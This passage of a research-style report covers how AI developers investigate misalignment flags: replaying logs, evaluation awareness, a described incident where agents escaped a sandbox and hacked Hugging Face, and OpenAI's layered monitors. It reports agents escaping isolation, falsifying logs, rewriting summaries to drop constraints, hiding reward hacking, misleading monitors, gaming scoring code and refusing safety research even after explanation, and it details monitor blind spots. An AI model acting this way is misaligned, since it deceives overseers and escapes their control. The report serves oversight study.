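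The GPT-5.5 replay shows how the method can help with triage. The monitor flagged slightly more misbehaviour in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. OpenAI grouped the flagged sessions by the user's situation and what the agent had done wrong, and after human review the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Staff could then examine a manageable number of patterns, such as an agent changing things when the user had only asked a question. When OpenAI later replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model received about 53% fewer flags rated 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers these results more informative about use by its own staff than by customers, because the two groups do different work.

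### When "not reproduced" means little

A model's recognition of a test, called evaluation awareness, makes it risky to dismiss a flag because a follow-up test found nothing.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of how much the replays resembled tests. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test. They also searched the tested model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the answer.

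| | Real ChatGPT traffic | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model asked about the transcript calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

Ordinary tests were recognisable mainly by their format, such as a request for a file named "solution.py". Real conversations that looked like tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The low rates may not hold for agents, since Hsu and Arnesen later found that models mentioned tests far more often in real coding sessions.

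Suppose a flagged behaviour is real and appears in 10% of runs, but never when the model recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of ordinary test runs, the behaviour will appear in only 1% of them, and an investigator who tries 30 runs has a 74% chance of seeing nothing. If it recognises 5% of replays, the chance of seeing nothing in 30 runs is only 5%. Starting from even odds that the flag is true, a clean result leaves its probability at 43% after the ordinary test and 5% after the replay. (These recognition rates are invented. A transcript that looks like a test to a judge doesn't always change what the model does.)

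Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra. In a statement quoted by Transformer, Apollo said the model's low rate of misbehaviour did "not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment because the model so often noticed it was being tested. A flag should stay open when the model notices the follow-up tests this often.

Written reasoning may also stop showing when a model is thinking about its graders. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a test in which a model could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs with an early version of o3 to 2.7% with the released version, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

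Metagaming is a problem even for a perfect replay. A model that behaves well because it expects someone to check might misbehave when it assumes nobody is keeping a record. OpenAI's sample left out Temporary Chats, where a model might be most likely to make that assumption.

### Realistic tests for situations without records

For some flags, an operator has no suitable records of the work or is unwilling to replay them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make an artificial environment more convincing, to test whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. They built on Petri and added the tools and detailed instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after reconstructing both from the agent's traffic.

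To check the environment separately from the tasks, the researchers took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks and ran those tasks again in the artificial environment. Models then saw a real transcript and an artificial one and had to say which was the test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because these were more sensitive and had higher stakes than everyday coding.

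A more realistic environment can't remove suspicion that comes from the task itself. The model will also be suspicious when a real customer sets a strange or sensitive task, so a test that copies a flagged task should keep the features that made it strange and remove only the clues that come from the simulation.

AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. The judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked some of them and found that all of those were false alarms, usually because the model had given a sensible reason for a poor choice. Petri also rolls back conversations and tries again, which complicated the counts. A model might mention a test in one branch and not in the next, so Souly and colleagues reported separate figures for the last branch, any branch and the average across branches. An investigator who reports a single elicitation rate from such a tool should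 say which of these it is.

One behaviour from the tests also appeared in real work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 had often refused to help with safety research in the scenarios, and Sonnet then refused twice to help AISI's own researchers. In one case it complied after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered. The researchers repeated the request with Opus, which refused despite the explanation. Two cases are too few to estimate how common such refusals are, but they show that the refusals weren't just a product of the test environment.

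### What outsiders can do without private logs

Only the company that runs a chatbot can replay its private conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with its newer models and compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT.

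The forecasts from WildChat were less accurate but still useful, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 across three models, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, better than the 50% expected from guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, also found that WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although they predated the behaviour by years. An outsider who had noticed calculator hacking could have used WildChat to estimate how common it was.

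But individual estimates can be far off. For 95% of the predictions, the error was within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to agents' work, such as misreporting what tools did, than for the rest. This is unsurprising, because two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The result for calculator hacking, one of the six, seems to be a lucky exception.

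Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for deceptive behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because the answer alone often doesn't show what the model was unsure about.

A public collection of conversations also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to check the answers for misalignment. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This was unexpected, because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in elaborate scenarios, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats.

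Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as agreeing to too much or making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this can't rule out a shared bias.

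## The Hugging Face incident: reproducing a flagged behaviour from its description

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers had only OpenAI's public account of the incident and no transcripts to replay. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour from that account, first by hand and then with an auditing agent.

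The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They found that they could leave messages for each other on a server that supplied them with software. They then got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

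### Four behaviours in hand-built replicas

Following a talk by OpenAI staff, Slocum and colleagues divided the incident into four behaviours and built a small replica of OpenAI's set-up for each. They ran several public models in these replicas, with 64 runs for each behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the transcripts, and the researchers read many of them.

| Behaviour | Task in the replica | How often it appeared |
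|---|---|---|
| Writing files to a shared server that is not meant for them | Fill in blood-test results from online files that the agent can't reach | In 7 of 64 runs for one model, GLM 5.2 |
| Asking other agents for help | Analyse a protein file that is missing | Rarely |
| Posting solutions and security holes for others | Solve an impossible hacking task near a board where agents ask for internet access | Very different rates for different models |
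| Using what others posted to reach an outside system | Solve an impossible hacking task whose answer is on a mock Hugging Face | Very often |

GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, tried to get around the internet block in all 64 of its blood-test runs. Its output included reservations about hacking in only two of them, and it went ahead both times. In 47 runs, however, its output included concerns that making up the missing data would be wrong. A test for fabricated data might therefore have given GLM 5.2 a good result and missed its tendency to hack.

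How often a model posted security holes depended mostly on whether it paid attention to other agents. GLM 5.2 mentioned other agents in its reasoning only 2% of the time, despite obvious signs that they were there. Its successor, GLM 5.3, mentioned them 92% of the time and often shared what it had found. A result for one version of a model may therefore be a poor predictor of how the next version behaves.

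GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the real attack, but Slocum and colleagues could not test it on the last two behaviours because its safeguards against hacking blocked the tasks. Commercial models' safeguards also blocked Hugging Face when it tried to analyse its own logs of the attack, so it used GLM 5.2 instead.

### From a description to a test

Building the replicas took a lot of skilled work, and Slocum and colleagues thought they had succeeded only because they knew what they were looking for. For the automated version, they built an auditing agent on Petri and gave it only a general description of each behaviour. The agent had to invent the scenario and simulate the target's tools. GLM 5.2 was both the auditing agent and the target, and Claude Opus 4.8 was again the judge. The method elicited all four behaviours.

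Some behaviours took far more attempts to reproduce than others. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An 80% chance therefore takes about 1.6/*p* attempts, which is 16 if one attempt in ten succeeds and 160 if one in a hundred does. Attempts to reproduce the agent asking other agents for help had the lowest success rate, and they made up most of the attempts needed to reproduce all four behaviours.

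To reduce the computing needed, Slocum and colleagues ran the attempts in waves. Before each wave, another copy of GLM 5.2 read the previous transcripts and suggested new ideas for scenarios. They call this in-context reinforcement learning, because the system improves by trial and error without any change to the model. The method cut the computing needed for an 80% chance of eliciting a request for help by a factor of 2.2, like going from 160 attempts to about 73. They tried it only on that behaviour.

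A triage team that can run only a few attempts could easily dismiss a true flag. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a team that runs 20 has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. Running many attempts can make a false flag look true. If the judge wrongly reports the behaviour in one attempt out of 200, then 160 attempts have a 55% chance of producing at least one false success, even if the target never does what the flag describes. Someone can catch that error by reading the transcript. A harder problem is an auditing agent that keeps adjusting its scenario until almost any model would misbehave. Slocum and colleagues tested only behaviours that had occurred, so giving the agent descriptions of invented incidents would be a useful next experiment.

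A real flag usually comes with more than a description. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compared auditing agents that received the same written instructions with either no supporting material, a real codebase or transcripts, and found that this context can affect what the agents elicit. An investigator who has the flagged transcript should therefore consider giving it to the auditing agent, and report doing so.

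### When one agent in 10,000 is enough

Even a low rate of requests for help could have produced some among the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. If only one agent in 10,000 would post such a request unprompted, a test of 64 runs would have less than a 1% chance of showing one, while 30,000 agents would have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

One request was enough to change what the other agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents were posting on the main board within hours of the first message, and that over 90% of those active on it during the attack joined in. In Slocum and colleagues' replicas, a single real agent worked among simulated ones, so its message could not set off this kind of imitation. This means the rates from the replicas can't be multiplied together to estimate the chance of the whole incident.

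### Targets that read the scoring code

In the test for requests for help, some targets found a flaw in the service that hosted the replica. They downloaded the replica's source code, read how the scoring worked and changed their behaviour to suit it. They concluded that asking other agents for help would improve their score, although this was the misbehaviour the test measured.

Here, targets misbehaved because they thought the test rewarded it, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave better than usual when it notices a test. A request made to earn a higher score is evidence that the model seeks high scores, but not that it would turn to other agents when stuck. Slocum and colleagues therefore left out every run in which the target had read the code.

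Leaving out these runs can change the rate a great deal. Suppose 14 of 64 targets read the code and ten of them then ask for help, while two of the other 50 do so. The rate is 19% with all the runs and 4% without those 14. Nobody knows how the 14 would have behaved if they had been unable to read the code. If none would have asked for help, the true rate is 3%, and if all of them would have, it is 25%. (These numbers are invented.)

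The excluded runs may also be the ones that most resemble the incident. A target that breaks into the test environment to study the scoring is unusually persistent and curious, as were the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would be better to block that access and repeat the runs, so that the most persistent targets stay in the sample. Even then, targets may guess what a test rewards without reading any code. Many targets suspected they were being tested, most often on whether they would make up data.

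### What made the original model do it

The replicas show that some public models can be brought to do what OpenAI's agents did. Explaining why OpenAI's model did it requires different evidence. Wang and colleagues, whose ROGUE-AI system builds a control for each incident, write the effect of a hazard as

τ_M = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

where *M* is the model and the experimenter decides whether the hazard is present. Slocum and colleagues' main results give only the first probability, for models other than the one chiefly responsible. All four replicas set impossible tasks, so they can't show whether agents would have behaved better with tasks they could solve.

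The original records contain strong indirect evidence on that point. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. But agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board, and hard tasks tend to require more reasoning. Giving agents solvable and impossible tasks with the same limits on reasoning would help to separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of more reasoning.

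In one informative comparison, Slocum and colleagues added a sentence to the standing instructions telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate with other agents when this was helpful. Requests for help became much more frequent. The sentence was a rough substitute for the teamwork training that OpenAI's internal model had received, but a model may read it as permission, or even as a hint to contact someone. The result shows that encouragement matters, but it is weak evidence that training caused the original behaviour.

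OpenAI's training records provide better evidence. The company trains its models to work together through an official tool, but in rare cases some had learned to communicate through improvised channels when the tool was off. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The model had also trained while an earlier message board was available. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training with the official tool. Training a similar model without that tool would directly test this explanation, and none of the public models can be used in its place.

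The replicas also differ from the incident in ways that could push the rates up or down. They offer fewer things to try, so a target may concentrate on the few that lead to misbehaviour. The help-request replica also contained notes implying that other agents had found files like the missing one. Slocum and colleagues don't know what notes the original agents saw, and think their replica is most likely to be wrong here. Under the rules that Wang and colleagues follow, a replica fails the check if it adds a hint that wasn't in the source.

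These rates don't apply to OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model attacks surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and standing instructions that OpenAI's products use could cut this tendency more than a hundredfold.

### What the original records showed

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They could therefore look for the reasons these particular agents wrote down at the time.

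An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the program that would score them, or access to it. It also found that 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scoring program, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or transcripts.

The fourth replica is less faithful than it looks. In the replica, the target reads in the task's notes that the answer is on Hugging Face and breaks in to get it. Within hours of setting up the board, the original agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.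 Hiding the answers better would stop the target in the replica but would not have removed the main motive for the July attack.

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts differ in emphasis. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications carefully.

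The investigation also showed that records can be incomplete or false. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. To check the larger set, the investigators tried to match 100 random messages from the board to their authors, and succeeded for 99. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result, so a log that an agent can alter is not good evidence of what the agent did. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

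The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, at a cost of about $400,000. The model made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It was also an awkward choice of analyst because it was one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its work but were not confident that they would have caught any.

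Even complete records can't show what the agents would have done in other circumstances. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes telling the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching closely, to see whether it hacks less. Less hacking would suggest that the model knew OpenAI would object. This experiment requires the original model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

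The Decoder reported that METR had earlier called for investigations that also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes would work. Both questions fell outside the agreed scope, so Wijk and colleagues did not verify OpenAI's account of the training causes.

### The flags before the attack

OpenAI had several flags about this behaviour weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the software server to exchange messages, but said the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had failed, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the security holes it knew about, moved to a fresh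 server and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

The staff who handled the June alert had established what happened, but not whether it would happen again or what it could lead to. Their findings were detailed enough to describe at least the first two behaviours to an auditing agent. A small trial on the fresh server might also have helped, though it would probably have missed the first message if only one agent in several thousand was likely to write it. The testers could have avoided that problem by posting a message themselves and watching how the agents responded. Slocum and colleagues' replica explains the original behaviour less well because it used planted notes, but in early July planting notes would have made a trial more useful as a warning.

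## OpenAI's monitoring layers: investigating flags as they arrive

When a security monitor raised the alert about the message board in June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated it by hand and let the evaluation continue. On 29 October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system in which AI agents do much of this investigation, often while the flagged work is still running.

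In the Hugging Face incident, the attack began in evaluations that OpenAI was not monitoring for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and tool-using session of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all their reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards). It also monitors most work by models it rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking, and everything its staff do with Codex, its coding agent.

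### One flag, from probe to responder

Suppose an agent taking a coding test can't download a file it needs. It finds an employee's password in a settings file and uses it to get the missing file from a server not mentioned in the task.

The agent's activity first goes through activation probes, small classifiers that check for worrying patterns in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total exceeds a threshold. This takes little computing because the model has already calculated the numbers. OpenAI has tuned its probes to miss as little as possible, which leads to more false alarms.

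Research outside OpenAI provides evidence that probes can work. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it (*Models know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026). But a probe that recognises one kind of misbehaviour may miss others. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes catch unknown kinds, so it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

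Reinforcement learning runs of the most advanced models and staff's use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the next layer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they would raise too many false alarms there.

In the next layer, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool calls. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It would probably flag the borrowed password. But the recent conversation may not show whether anyone had allowed the agent to use the password, because agents on long jobs periodically replace their earlier work with a summary to make room for new text.

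An investigative agent then looks at the wider record. It can check what the test was for, read the available transcripts from before each summary and reconstruct the order of events. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment, for instance to search thousands of commands for other uses of the password. If the test's designers supplied the password for the tested agent to use, the flag is a false positive.

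OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (the closed environment it works in) or entering a system without permission. In the example, it would check whether the agent still had access to the server. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that deserves research even if it poses no immediate danger. It might examine why the agent took a password instead of reporting that the file was missing.

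For evaluations, reinforcement learning and staff's use of Codex, a further layer compares the transcripts with network logs, other system records and earlier incidents. The logs would show whether the agent reached the server. This comparison matters because agents can falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased model that rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work, so as to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such edits, which an investigator that trusted the latest summary could have missed.

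The security investigator uses all this to decide whether to alert a person. The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the affected work automatically. Meanwhile, alignment reviewers compare reports from different cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns.

### Records instead of new trials

In the published accounts, the investigator examines evidence of what happened and does not run new trials of the flagged model. NDTV Profit describes the code it runs as a way to examine evidence, and neither that account nor Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) mentions the investigator giving the model the same task again. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing, which deliberately puts a model under pressure, separately from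 monitoring.

The system is well suited to checking whether the flagged event happened, because it combines the agent's account with records that the agent may not have been able to alter. It can also reject a flag when the wider context makes the action legitimate.

Comparing cases may reveal that other agents have borrowed passwords, but those agents had different tasks and instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether this agent would do it again. To test that, someone has to restart the agent from the moment before it opened the settings file, with a stand-in for the server, and count how often it borrows the password over several runs.

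The records can suggest a cause but can't confirm it. The agent may have written that it used the password because the task was urgent, but only a rerun without the urgency would show whether that mattered. OpenAI plans to run new trials after the first investigation, using resampling and paired evaluations to explain the incidents it reported on 20 October.

Leaving trials out of the first hour makes sense. A responder deciding whether to cut off an agent's access needs to know what the agent has done, and can find out later whether it would do the same in another run. Trials also take time, and rerunning an agent that has just found a way out of its sandbox is risky unless the new sandbox is more secure than the original. These reasons don't apply to the flags the alignment investigator handles, which are interesting but not urgent. A few dozen trials of each would give researchers a much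 better idea of which ones deserve attention.

Reading the records also takes a lot of computing power. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had OpenAI raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) per minute. OpenAI can't use that much computing power on every flag, so the layers that need less come first.

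### Estimating how often it happens

Of the four questions, prevalence has the largest gap between what the system could measure and what OpenAI has published. The monitors cover nearly all the relevant traffic, so OpenAI could count confirmed cases and divide by the number of sessions. But OpenAI warned that the six incident reports it published don't reflect how often misalignment occurs.

The random 5% would help with such a count. Suppose that in one month the later layers confirm 40 bad sessions among those that the probes flagged, and three more in the random sample of the rest. Each of the three stands for 20 sessions, so the estimated total is

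40 + 3 / 0.05 = 100

The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on three cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52 to 215. It also assumes that the reviewer and investigator recognise every bad session they receive, and so share no blind spots with the probes.

The sample is a poor way to catch rare failures. If the probes never flag a kind of misbehaviour, each instance has a 5% chance of being sampled. The behaviour would have to occur 59 times for there to be a 95% chance that at least one instance reached the reviewer.

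The estimate covers only traffic that goes through the probes. The reviewer checks everything in Codex sessions and advanced training runs, but the estimate doesn't measure how much of it the reviewer wrongly clears. Measuring that would require someone else to examine a sample of the cleared sessions.

### How well the system works

Each layer receives only what the previous one passes on, so a real case can get lost at any of them. If *c* is the share of traffic that the system covers and each *p* is the chance that a layer passes on a real case, then

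P(a person sees it) = *c* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

With full coverage and four layers that each pass on 95% of real cases, about 81% reach a person. Passing on 5% of unflagged traffic raises that by only 0.2 percentage points, so its value lies almost entirely in measurement. In July 2026, *c* was zero for the evaluations where the attack began, and a better monitor elsewhere would have made no difference. (The 95% is invented, and the layers' mistakes may be related.)

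OpenAI tested the system by running it on the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. It alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. This is a fairer test of the monitors than OpenAI's earlier replays of its long-running agent, because the recording was certain to contain misbehaviour, while the agent might have attempted nothing wrong the second time. But OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

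OpenAI believes the warning would have given its responders time to stop the agents. However, its staff did not stop the run in response to the June alert. An early alert helps only if the person who receives it finds it convincing, and the replay did not test whether responders would.

The September case is better evidence, because no one knew in advance what the monitors would have to detect. A model in a training run used DNS queries, which computers normally send to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

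Two successes leave the detection rate very uncertain. A system that caught only 22% of escapes would still catch both of two randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time. The replay and the September case are also not a random sample, because OpenAI can report only the escapes it knows about.

OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks and red-teaming, and audits its current internal traffic. The audits should be the most informative about ordinary work, since nobody designed those sessions to contain a particular fault. OpenAI published no numerical detection rates, and the press accounts give no false-alarm rate, but OpenAI did report that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of that advantage comes from the instructions, which OpenAI had optimised for Sol.

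False alarms are evidently frequent enough to affect how OpenAI uses the system. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can reach a responder at any hour. Alerts from other traffic reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned alerts off for Codex sessions. The Hugging Face attack came out of an evaluation, and an alert raised by an evaluation on a Friday evening could now wait about 60 hours for a person, twice the 30 hours of warning in the replay. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. False alarms would then interrupt work instead of tiring staff.

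### What has changed since March

In March 2026, OpenAI's main monitor for its staff's coding sessions was GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read each conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the more serious cases went to people. Other models, some of them older, also reviewed the same sessions. No separate investigator gathered further evidence before a person saw the case.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported at the time that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in open-ended real traffic. The company said it would need more targeted control evaluations (tests in which an agent tries to get past the safeguards) and more red-teaming. The monitor had a perfect score on one test, in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but that test covered a known kind of sabotage and doesn't give the miss rate for everything agents might do in ordinary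 work.

By October, OpenAI had adopted the kinds of test it had said were missing, and the random 5% let it look in real traffic for cases the probes had missed. Both changes improved the method, but without published rates, outsiders can't tell how many cases the system misses or whether it misses fewer than the March version did. Diario TI also reports that outside reviewers found weaknesses in the version OpenAI was using until July.

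Outsiders may learn more from agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with four independent assessors. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Zvi Mowshowitz, one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would have revealed the attempts. OpenAI has promised Apollo access to flagged behaviours and computing power for its own tests, so Apollo could follow up a flag with new trials. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they will get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

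### Why OpenAI keeps verdicts out of the reward

When its monitors flag a training run in which a model cheated, OpenAI deliberately doesn't lower the model's reward for that attempt. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer cheating, but also by no longer writing about cheating in its reasoning. OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their rewards while hiding it in what they wrote.

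A small example shows how training can favour concealment. Suppose a task has no honest solution, so an honest attempt earns 0, while successful cheating earns 1 and a flag costs 2. The monitor flags 90% of the cheating that the reasoning describes openly and 10% of the cheating that it leaves out. The average rewards are then:

- honest attempt: 0
- open cheating: 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8
- concealed cheating: 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8

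Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so it would push the model towards concealed cheating. If cheating earns *r*, a flag subtracts *k* and the monitor catches concealed cheating with probability *q*, then concealed cheating has a positive expected score whenever *r* > *qk*. In this example, a penalty above 10 would make that score negative. But each false alarm would then severely penalise an honest answer, and the model might learn to conceal its cheating well enough to push *q* below 10%.

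OpenAI also keeps the flagged attempt in the training data. Removing it would have a similar effect, because the only cheating left for the model to learn from would be what the monitor missed. The monitoring runs asynchronously, so training continues without waiting for a verdict.

The drawback is that the model still earns its reward for cheating, so training may strengthen the behaviour the monitor just caught. Developers can address this by fixing the task, for example by closing the loophole or removing problems that can't be solved honestly. This changes which behaviour earns reward on every attempt, whether or not the model writes about cheating. The monitor's verdicts can also affect training through people's decisions, as when OpenAI paused its runs in September. Repeatedly changing the training until the monitor stops raising flags could still favour models that conceal their behaviour,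 though more slowly than penalising each attempt would.

A model's written reasoning may become less informative even if developers leave the reward alone. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), researchers found that reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. They also found that base models that predict text better tend to be better at solving problems without writing out steps. Control over written reasoning and the ability to solve problems without it are both imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour. Still, the researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

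### Monitoring at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also has language models review its staff's use of its AI systems, but it does so afterwards, with monitors weaker than the models they watch. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against this monitor, a policy close to OpenAI's. According to Diario TI, which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company reviews only a 0.2% sample of some traffic. The incidents in its hacking evaluations occurred in traffic sampled at this rate.

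Late review can leave an event undiscovered for a long time. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company detected it 72 days later, on 28 September. After such a delay, an investigator can still work out what happened from the records, but it is too late to intervene.

Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In an incident involving Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was shown the reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was hidden. The model had apparently written justifications that the monitor accepted. Removing the reasoning would discard useful evidence of intent, so it would be sensible to review each case with and without it and investigate when the verdicts differ. This matters particularly for an investigator that reads an agent's whole history, because it will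 see the agent's justifications many times.

Anthropic has published error rates for a different task, detecting people who misuse its models. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each conversation immediately after replying. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they leave out harmful conversations that both missed. They probably don't apply to detecting misalignment, since a model that was hiding its own misconduct might also leave it out of its self-assessment.

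In June 2026, Google DeepMind presented plans to treat agents as possible insider threats, like disloyal employees, and to judge monitoring by its coverage, ability to detect misbehaviour and response time. Diario TI reports that an internal prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks, and that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness. This resembles the harmless explanation OpenAI considered for its October incidents, and it needs the same kind of test against the alternative.

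Customers do more of the investigating when AI systems are used outside the companies that develop them. The external version of OpenAI's monitoring system can pause a conversation and alert a business's security team, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for customers who don't want Anthropic to keep their conversations. Automated monitors look for suspicious patterns across many requests, then give the customer a report that contains neither the prompts nor the responses. The customer's security team has to find those in its own storage. Because the team also has the original instructions and its own software, it may be better able than the developer to rerun the request in a safe copy of the system.

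## How many repeats a verdict needs when outputs vary

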